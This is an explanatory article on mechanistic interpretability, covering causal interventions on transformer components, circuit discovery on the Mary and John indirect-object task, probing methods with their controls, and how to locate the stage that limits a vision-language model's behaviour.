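# Identifying which internal components of a neural network causally support a capability

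## What it means for a part of a network to support a capability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute and how they combine to produce its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Engineers specify how such a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. A model can therefore acquire an ability that nobody can locate inside it.

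A part of a network causally supports a capability if changing what that part computes, while the rest runs as usual, changes how well the network performs across the situations that the capability covers. Whether a part meets this definition depends on what the experimenter counts as a part, what they count as a change, and which inputs they use to measure performance.

### A transformer as a sum

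Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it is small, each vector has 768 entries. The model keeps one running vector at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, while the stream itself does no processing.

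Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the last token computes a weight for each position up to its own, makes a transformed copy of the vector at each, and adds the weighted sum of these copies to the last token's vector. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function, and maps the result back to the original size. The entries of the longer list are the neurons.

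GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If x is the state entering a layer, h₁ to h₁₂ are the heads and m is the MLP, then the layer computes

x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

and passes x″ on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the same equations in fuller notation. Like Elhage and colleagues, they leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that precedes each read.

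The state after the last layer is the starting vector plus everything that every head and MLP added. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of this final state with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

The final state is a sum, so each logit is also a sum, up to the rescaling, with one term per component. That term measures only the component's direct effect on the output. A head in layer 3 also changes the input to layers 4 to 12, and those layers respond non-linearly, so the full effects of components do not add up the way their vectors do.

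### The Mary and John prompt

Much of the evidence on locating components comes from prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave to GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and a plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the model's performance to a circuit (a connected subset of components) of 26 attention heads.

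Their main measure was the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Under softmax, the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. Its mean over 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

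The subtraction removes whatever raises both names' logits equally, so a component that only signals "a name comes next" has no effect on the logit difference. This makes the metric useful for studying how the model picks between names, but misleading for studying why it produces a name at all. The choice of score also changes how well the model appears to perform. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports roughly 80% accuracy for GPT-2 small on the same task, probably because accuracy requires the right name to beat every other token, not just "John".

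Experiments on this task also need a counterfactual for each prompt, a second prompt that differs only in the information under study. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the right answer without changing the length, grammar or topic. Wang and colleagues instead put three unrelated names in the three slots. This keeps the sentence's structure but removes the evidence for either answer, so no single answer is plausible.

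### Changing one activation

An activation is whatever numbers a component outputs on a given input. An intervention overwrites it. Researchers write do(a := v) for the operation of running the network, setting the activation a to the value v, and letting everything downstream compute as usual. The notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. If m is the measure of behaviour, here the logit difference, and x is the prompt, then the effect of the intervention is

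effect = m(x) − m(x; do(a := v))

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call this the indirect effect, because it measures how much of the input's influence on the output runs through a. Suppose the logit difference on the Mary and John prompt is 3.5, and falls to 1.5 when one head's output is replaced with its value on the counterfactual partner. The effect is 2.0 for that head, that prompt and that replacement value. Setting v to zero or to an average over many prompts might have given a different number.

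Observing an activation can show that it predicts a model's answer, but setting it tests whether it affects the answer. Suppose an earlier component drives both the answer and a neuron that fires whenever a name occurs twice, and no later component uses the neuron's output. The neuron's activation would predict the answer very well on varied prompts, but overwriting it would change nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a chat model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations in a layer accompany refusals, researchers may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the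 effect will persist under a new style of attack.

Networks are unusually well suited to experiments of this kind because a researcher can read every activation exactly, overwrite a single number, and rerun the same prompt with the same weights as often as needed. The network does not heal or learn between runs. Neuroscientists have none of these advantages. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song-related brain region disrupted singing at once, whereas destroying the region caused only temporary deficits. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect overstated the region's own contribution.

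Exact control does not remove that problem from networks. After a researcher disables one attention head, later components may change their output and partly compensate within the same run. The value that replaces the head's output may also put the network in a state that no real input produces. Exact control does let the researcher measure these side effects directly.

### The choice of component

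*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines a component as anything in the network that takes a signal, processes it and outputs an activation. Parts of many sizes fit this definition. Researchers also intervene on directions in activation space, which don't correspond to any single piece of the architecture.

| Component | What the researcher overwrites | How many in GPT-2 small |
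|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One number inside an MLP | 36,864 |
| Attention head | The vector that the head adds to the stream | 144 |
| MLP block | The vector that the whole MLP adds | 12 |
| Layer | The full state of the stream after that layer | 12 |
| Direction or subspace | A weighted combination of many numbers in a state | No fixed number |
| Module | The output of a large unit, such as the image encoder of a model that also reads pictures | The model is a single module |

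A researcher can test neurons and heads one by one because the network's architecture defines them. Sets of neurons are harder to test, since n neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets. Mueller and colleagues point out that directions that do not line up with neurons require an extra search procedure. These directions may still be the right choice, because networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons.

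Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of component as a hypothesis that the experiment may refute. They cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode the details of a task from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for those details. A search for a single responsible neuron would have missed the information that the remaining neurons carried together.

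In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much the choice matters in five language models on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and the Mary and John task. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated every component's influence on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the prompts. They did this twice, once with heads and MLP blocks and once with single neurons.

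When the components were heads and MLP blocks, the circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's list, but the same parts also appeared for other tasks. Zeroing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. When the components were neurons, removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's, but the shared neurons covered a median of just 3.9% of each prompt's list. For addition, analyzing heads and MLP blocks identifies parts that nearly every task needs, while analyzing neurons gives a list that mostly changes from one sum to the next.

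Part of the coarse result follows from the size of MLP blocks. Each block holds thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block and use different neurons within it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the blocks made up about 4% of the available components but as much as 41% of a circuit. The result also depends on the method used to estimate influence. On a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical), the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, while circuits from the first method and a second method for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The measured overlap therefore partly reflects the scoring method, not only the model.

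### Behaviour and capability

A behaviour is a measured pattern of outputs on a particular set of inputs. A capability is the general ability that the behaviour is supposed to reveal. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", but it is hard to say when a network is trying. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a computable version, under which a model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompt wordings stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes to the questions or wording. Even under this definition, a poor score on one set of prompts does not prove that the model lacks the capability, since other prompts may bring it out.

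Experiments on components use a particular set of prompts, so they directly locate the source of a model's behaviour on those prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how well such findings generalise to other prompts. They built 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter but not the rule that determines the right answer. They located a circuit for each variant, then ran it on another variant of the same task with the rest of the model disabled, to see whether it still reproduced the full model's behaviour. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

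One of the tasks lists objects and the boxes that hold them, then asks what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit located on questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the full model's logit difference on those questions but 27% on questions about the eighth object, although most people would say both kinds of question test the same ability.

These failures are a matter of degree, since even the pairs in which neither circuit transferred shared many connections, with a median overlap of 0.45 against 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. No addition or sequence-completion pair failed in both directions. But the circuit for the Mary and John task itself varies with the prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits depended on the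 order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes of wording in another model, Pythia. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise found that different templates for a single task trigger different circuits. A claim that certain heads support "identifying the indirect object" therefore needs testing on sentences unlike those used to find the heads.

### Four questions about a component

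The question "Which part does it?" combines several questions that call for different experiments. Hu and colleagues separate these questions by ordering the steps from an observation to a mechanism.

*Is the distinction present in a state?* In the Mary and John case, it is present if one can tell from the activations at some point which name occurs twice. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that point.

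A network may not use all the information that can be decoded from it. Hu and colleagues cite research on human vision in which the category of an object people saw could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those regions predicted how people categorised it. To test whether a network uses a piece of information, a researcher changes that information and checks whether the logit difference changes.

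Disabling a component can show that it matters without showing what it does. If disabling a head lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the head might copy "Mary" to the output, suppress "John", or signal to later heads that a name has occurred twice. All three explanations fit the result, so the researcher has to test a prediction that differs between them. A head that copies names should do so for any name it attends to. Wang and colleagues passed names through the weights of three suspected copying heads and checked whether each name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

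Two attention heads that both matter might work in sequence or as parallel substitutes, and intervening on one at a time often cannot distinguish these arrangements. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice holding a planned movement in mind during a delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant motor area in one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Evidently, each hemisphere could hold the plan and restore it in the other, which the experimenters could not have established by silencing only one.

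Studies don't have to take the questions in this order, and answers to the last can reopen the choice of component. Hu and colleagues point to work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the heads that carried it out changed. In such a case, the finding that some head copies the name that occurs once is more durable than the finding that a specific head does so.

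## Testing whether a stage's internal states carry a distinction

Training a probe changes the probe's weights but not the network's. If the probe then correctly predicts a property of new inputs from the network's activations, that property is decodable from those activations.

Many probes are linear. For an activation vector h, a linear probe computes

label probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

where A holds one row of weights per label and b one constant per label. Each label's score is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in h (plus a constant), which is also how a transformer scores tokens in its last step. A non-linear probe puts one or two layers of neurons between h and the scores, so it can respond to combinations that no weighted sum captures.

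### A probe from start to finish

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested whether language models keep track of which items are paired. Each prompt contains a list of entities paired with tasks, some distracting text, and a question about one entity's task.

The probe must decode which of 25 possible tasks is paired with that entity. Ravulapalli and Chadha drew new entity-task pairs for every prompt, so the entity's name alone doesn't indicate its task. Guessing at random among all 25 tasks would be right 4% of the time. But a probe that detected only which six tasks occur in the prompt could be right 16.7% of the time by picking one of them at random, so only accuracy above 16.7% is evidence that the state carries the pairing.

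Next, they ran the model on the prompts and saved the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. They fitted a linear probe to some of the saved vectors and tested its accuracy on others. Researchers have to make every adjustable choice, including the layer, without looking at the test vectors. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their older plots because it used whichever layer had the best test accuracy.

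Near-duplicates must also stay on one side of the split. When Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (*What do your logits know?*, 2026) probed models that take images as input, they kept all questions about an image, and all its blurred or noisy copies, in the same split. Otherwise a probe could score well just by recognising the image.

The accuracy of Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe ended between 65% and 71% in Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, but stayed close to the 16.7% baseline in the two smallest models. The larger models' results show that a linear classifier can recover the pairing, or something that closely tracks it, from that layer, but not that later layers use it. In the two smallest models, this kind of probe did not find the pairing at this layer and position with this much training data. Those models might still hold it at another layer, or in a form that no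 linear probe can read.

### From the state to the answer

Conditional entropy, written H(Z | X), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows X and has unlimited computing power. It is 0 bits if X settles Z, and 1 bit if Z is still a coin toss. Let Z be the true label, R the network's state just before the output step, and S the scores that the network computes from R. The answer is the option with the highest score. Then

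H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | answer)

S is a function of R, and the answer is a function of S, so each step can lose information about Z but cannot add any. This is a case of the data-processing inequality.

Suppose a probe on R gives the right label on prompts where the model answers wrongly. It is tempting to conclude that the output step lost the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample in which Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, R equals Z, and the two scores are S = (0, Z − 2):

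| True label Z | State R | Scores S | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, −2) | zero |
| 1 | 1 | (0, −1) | zero |

The model always answers zero, so it is wrong half the time, while a probe on R is always right. The scores still contain all the information about Z, because the second score alone determines it. H(Z | R) and H(Z | S) are both 0 bits, while H(Z | answer) is 1 bit. The information is lost only when the model picks the higher score, and adding 1.5 to the second score would correct every answer. Testing the probe only on the model's errors would be especially misleading here, because Z = 1 in all of them. A "probe" that always outputs 1 without looking at the state would also be right every time.

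To test whether the output step loses information, a researcher can train one decoder on the states R and another on the scores S, then compare them on the same held-out prompts. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for Pythia-1.4B. On 193 prompts that the model got wrong late in training, the state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%. Their log losses (the average penalty for giving the right label a low probability) differed by 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. The comparison therefore showed no sign that the output step discards the pairing.

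The test was weak, however, because both decoders did about as well as guessing at random among the six listed tasks, and each had only 20 training examples per label. Early in training, the score decoder's log loss was 1.811 lower than the other decoder's. The scores cannot contain more information than the state that produces them, so this gap must come from how well each decoder fitted the data.

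A model's output scores can carry much more information than its answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models whether an image contained a particular object and requested a one-word reply, which carries at most one bit. A linear probe on the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B identified whether the object was small or large with 89% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 56% using only the scores for "Yes" and "No", but 81% using roughly the 70 highest scores. The number of other objects in the image, which was not part of the question, was also partly decodable from those 70 scores.

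### Information that a limited reader can use

The data-processing inequality also applies between the input and the network's states. BERT is a language model that gives each word a vector based on its sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used the inequality to prove that these vectors cannot contain more information about a word's grammatical role than the sentence does. If "carrying a distinction" meant only containing information about it, the raw text would always carry it at least as well as any layer.

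Layers can differ in how easily a limited reader can extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for this. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader is allowed to use. Then

H_V(Z | X) = the lowest average value of −log f(Z | X) that any predictor f in V achieves

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

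where H_V(Z) is the same quantity for a reader who does not see X. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is the ordinary mutual information between X and Z. If V is smaller, processing can increase it. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader who cannot break the code gains almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, this does not break the data-processing inequality, since processing only makes existing information more usable.

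A linear probe estimates how much information about a label a linear function can extract from a state, so the probe can fail even when the state determines the label exactly.

### Controls on a probe's success

A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that might learn to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb". The state then only needs to identify the word, because the probe has learned which part of speech goes with it.

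Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and gave that label to every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, an older language model:

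| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do equally well on real parts of speech, but the large non-linear ones could have done so mostly by memorising. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reduce their ability to memorise, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

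Accuracy is an insensitive measure of the difference between probes trained on real labels and probes trained on random ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. At one layer, a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the real labels took 85 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 470 kilobits.

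The random labels have to preserve the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful hidden states from failed ones. Such a probe could do well by detecting a state's position in the text and predicting the usual success rate at that position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they had detected more than position.

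Selectivity, which Barez and colleagues still present as the baseline for probe accuracy, depends on the network as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random part-of-speech labels fell substantially when the network under study was also random. A probe can memorise labels more easily when the network's activations make each word easy to identify. Low selectivity therefore doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful.

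Another control runs the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This shows how much information the probe can recover from the input and architecture alone, which shouldn't be credited to training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a BERT with random weights could predict whether film reviews were positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy.

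For a fuller test, it compared trained BERT with 100 random copies on 1,000 sentences. The p-value for each layer was

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / 101

Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than chance, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random networks, even in later layers, where the gap was larger. The random networks probably did well because they still give different words different vectors. The probe's input was the average of these vectors over a sentence, which retains traces of words such as "awful", and those words may be enough to predict sentiment. The probe's accuracy was therefore no evidence that BERT had learned to compute sentiment, though the result does not show that BERT lacks information about it.

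For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. In an experiment on the coordinates of places, the random versions of Pythia-160m kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and after the random layers the figure was still 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, so comparing them only with random guessing would have wrongly attributed to them structure that was already in the embeddings.

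Counterfactual minimal pairs control for shortcuts in the inputs. For example, if the label is whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening list, the Mary and John prompt and its counterfactual with "Mary gave" have the same opening clause but different labels. If the researcher also draws the names at random, the name before "gave" doesn't predict the label by itself, so a probe needs some trace of a match between that name and an earlier one. A pair rules out only shortcuts that depend on what it holds constant, and it cannot show whether the network or the probe computed the match.

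### Linear or non-linear probes

Suppose a state holds two independent yes-or-no facts, a and b, in two separate numbers, and the label is whether they differ. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, and if it minimises log loss, it does no better than assigning 50% to each label. A probe with one hidden layer can get all four right. The state determines the label, so the ordinary mutual information between them is 1 bit, but I_V is 0 for linear probes.

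The non-linear probe may have compared a with b itself, so its success doesn't show that the network ever did. Although the linear probe failed, the network's next MLP block is also non-linear and could make the same comparison in one step.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available. A probe's log loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between state and label, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a state that encodes the answer. They control for word identity by subtracting the information in a vector that depends on the word but not its context. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher than for this control in only 5 of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in all 11, by at most 12%.

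This argument holds if the question is what anyone could extract. For example, someone worried about private data leaking from a model's scores should assume that others can use a powerful probe. But an unlimited probe is the wrong tool for testing what the network itself has made available at some stage, because the probe's success may reflect its own computation. With enough data, it could recover almost anything that the input determines. It is better to use a probe about as powerful as the component that next takes the state as input. A linear probe approximates what one neuron can respond to, and a small non-linear probe approximates an MLP block.

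Running both a linear and a non-linear probe often shows whether a weak result is due to the probe being linear. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.961 and a one-hidden-layer probe 0.969 on one set of trained transformers. On another set, the linear probe scored only 0.560 and the non-linear one 0.525. The weak linear result was therefore not simply due to the probe being linear, although a different or larger probe might still have found the distinction.

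### Information that a network holds but does not need

Even a well-controlled probe cannot show that a network relies on the information the probe decodes. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They built a training set in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained one network on this set and another on an equal number of ordinary examples, then probed both for tense. For one type of recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had varied normally, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it could not have just memorised which verbs were in which tense.

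Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% for one network and 63.8% for the other. Both were still above chance, and the two networks still barely differed.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Shrinking the network's internal state left its accuracy unchanged but made *c* harder to decode, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information they don't use. Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by removing that property from the activations and measuring the change in behaviour.

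## Finding the stage that limits a behaviour

The stages of a network run in order, and each takes the previous stage's output as its input. The bottleneck of a behaviour is the stage whose improvement would help the behaviour most if the other stages stayed the same.

Much of the research on bottlenecks concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Engineers assemble these models from separate modules, so the borders between stages are clear. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and produces a vector for each patch. A connector, often a small MLP, converts these vectors into ones that a language model can read alongside the tokens of the question. The language model then produces the answer:

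answer = LM(C(E(image)), question)

Suppose that on 30% of images the encoder E preserves the detail a question asks about, the connector C loses nothing, and the language model uses the detail in 80% of the cases where it receives it. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the full model answers 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of questions correctly. The encoder is the bottleneck, because a perfect encoder would raise accuracy to 80%, while a perfect language model would raise it only to 30%.

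### Loss, non-use and narrow points

Researchers use the word "bottleneck" for three different situations. In the simplest, a stage loses a distinction: a reader can recover it from the stage's input but not from its output. In the notation of usable information, where V is the set of predictors available to the reader and Z is the label,

loss at a stage = I_V(input → Z) − I_V(output → Z)

The loss can be negative, because a stage can make a distinction easier to read.

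A distinction can also reach a stage in readable form but have no effect on the answer, which is called non-use. Non-use needs a different remedy from loss, because a better encoder does not help a language model that does not use what the encoder already provides.

A narrow point is a small part of the network that carries all of a distinction's influence on the answer. Disabling it would destroy the behaviour, but improving it might not change anything, because even a model that never makes a mistake can have a narrow point.

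Researchers can tell these situations apart with three main tests. They can try to read out the distinction after each stage to see where it disappears. They can give a stage correct or easier input, so that earlier stages cannot explain the errors that remain. Or they can train one stage at a time with equal budgets and compare the gains.

### An encoder and the model built on it

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) applied two of these tests to models built on four vision encoders. Each model connected one encoder to the same language model, Vicuna v1.5. The models' builders had trained only the connector, so each encoder was identical to its standalone version.

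One of the six tasks, low-level matching, is to find the point in one image that matches a reference point marked in another. The second image shows the same scene in different light or from another angle, and has four labelled points to choose from. For the direct readout, which needs no training, Fu and colleagues took the encoder's vectors at the five points and picked the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the reference. They then gave the whole model the same problem as a multiple-choice question, and asked it again with a blank image.

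The depth task asks which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. Here the readout did need training: a small network learned to predict depth from the encoder's vectors on a separate set of photographs. These are the accuracies for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text:

| Task | Direct readout | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 0.819 | 0.170 | 0.251 |
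| Semantic correspondence (the same part of two similar objects) | 0.536 | 0.225 | 0.298 |
| Object affordance (parts with the same function) | 0.411 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Depth | 0.887 | 0.653 | 0.597 |
| Art style | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.446 |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 0.598 | 0.315 | 0.311 |

On low-level matching, the whole model scored lower than it did with a blank image, and lower than the 25% expected from guessing. It did better on depth, but the image added less than 6 percentage points. The model scored 0.597 without the image, probably because the names of the objects give clues about which one is nearer.

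The gap also means that ranking the four encoders by the accuracy of the models built on them would give the wrong order. DINOv2 had the most accurate readout on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was not the most accurate on any of them.

However, the comparison favours the readout, because Fu and colleagues gave it the coordinates of the labelled points and the rule for comparing them. The whole model had to find the labels, work out what to compare and answer with a letter, so some of the gap may come from these extra steps. The model also received both images stitched into one. On the odd-one-out task, Fu and colleagues tried other models that accept several images separately, and the best, Qwen-VL, reached 0.430, still well below DINOv2's readout.

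They also checked whether the wording of the questions was the cause. They placed up to ten vectors in front of each question and trained only these vectors, using 1,000 examples. This raised accuracy only slightly.

### From the image to the answer

For four of the tasks, Fu and colleagues repeated the readout on the image vectors after the connector and after the layers of the language model. Accuracy mostly held up. With an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, the art-style readout improved in the later layers, while the whole model's accuracy stayed at 53%.

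With DINOv2, the art-style and object-affordance readouts fell sharply in the last layer. Fu and colleagues suggest that this layer is mainly devoted to producing words. The fall cannot explain the wrong answers, because the model computes its answer from the final state at the last token, and no later layer uses the states at the image positions.

The successful readouts make a large loss of information in the connector unlikely, but they show only that the information remains at the image positions. To affect the answer, it must also reach the position where the model predicts the next token.

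*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines how visual information moves from image positions to text positions. The experiment runs the same question with two images of different objects, then replaces the states at all text positions, in every layer of one run, with those from the other, so that the text and image positions carry conflicting information. On questions about spatial relations, the answer matched the information at the text positions 98% of the time for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones, so the visual information had moved there before the model answered. When the task was to locate an object, the answer mostly matched the image positions for synthetic images but the text positions for natural ones. The route visual information takes can therefore depend on the kind of image as well as the task.

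The stage that limits a behaviour can also depend on the prompt, because the same stage may use a distinction under one prompt and not under another. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) patched directions that encode spatial position in ten vision-language models. These directions affected the scores of answer words only from the middle layers onwards. In most of the models, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning in text stopped the patch from immediately changing the top-scoring word, while prompts that directed the model to the image did not.

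Expectations the language model learned from text may override visual information even when that information reaches it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models on images that conflict with such expectations, and found that the models' states encoded the visible property even when the answer followed the expectation. The visible colour ended with a higher score than the expected colour on 58% of samples in the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2, and on 87% in the 26-billion-parameter version. This fits Fu and colleagues' results, in which the models chose each letter about as often with a real image as with a blank one.

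### Training one stage at a time

Fu and colleagues then trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, and gave each stage 16.7 million trainable parameters, as many as the full connector has. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. The clearest exception was the odd-one-out task, where the gains were small, perhaps because the training images did not resemble the test images closely enough.

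Training the language model also reduced its preference for certain letters. Fu and colleagues measured this preference by the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |p(letter) − q(letter)|

where p is the share of the model's answers that name a letter and q is the share of correct answers that do. On low-level matching, the distance was 0.494 for the original model, 0.500 after training the encoder, 0.364 after training the connector and 0.121 after training the language model. On depth, the original model already had a distance of only 0.043, and training the language model raised it to 0.103. A model that chose letters at random in the right proportions would have a distance of zero, so a lower distance shows less bias, but not better use of the image.

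A larger gain from training the language model does not show that it is the limiting stage, because the same number of trainable parameters can improve one stage more than another. In the example at the start of this section, the same budget might raise the encoder's success rate from 30% to 32% and the language model's from 80% to 100%. Training the encoder would then bring the whole model to 25.6%, and training the language model would bring it to 30%. Judged by these results, the language model would seem to be the limiting stage, although the encoder still loses the detail on 70% of images.

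Retraining one stage can also compensate for a fault in another, so a successful repair doesn't show which stage was at fault. In the earlier counterexample, the state R equals the label Z, but the output step turns R into the scores (0, R − 2) and always answers zero. Retraining the stage before the output step to produce R = 3Z would correct every answer, because the second score would then be −2 when Z is 0 and 1 when Z is 1.

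For Fu and colleagues' models, the evidence that the language model is the limiting stage comes from the readouts and the training together. The readouts show that the earlier stages provide usable information, which the training result alone could not establish. It is less clear why the language model failed to use that information. After training, its attention to the labelled points increased, especially in layers 4 to 6, so part of the original problem may have been finding the points rather than comparing the image content at them.

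### Evidence against the encoder

An earlier diagnosis put the blame on the encoder. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, attributed failures of vision-language models to weaknesses in their vision encoders and proposed combining several encoders. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, tested this by training linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the connector and the language model. For LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, the accuracies were:

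| Task | Probe after encoder | Probe after connector | Probe after language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

On breeds and species, nearly all of the fall occurs between the connector and the output of the language model. But this comparison favours the probe, because its training examples pair each breed's appearance with its name, while the language model must already have learned that link. Only 0.17% of the samples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data concern dog breeds, so the model may never have learned which name goes with which visual pattern, even though the encoder clearly separates the breeds.

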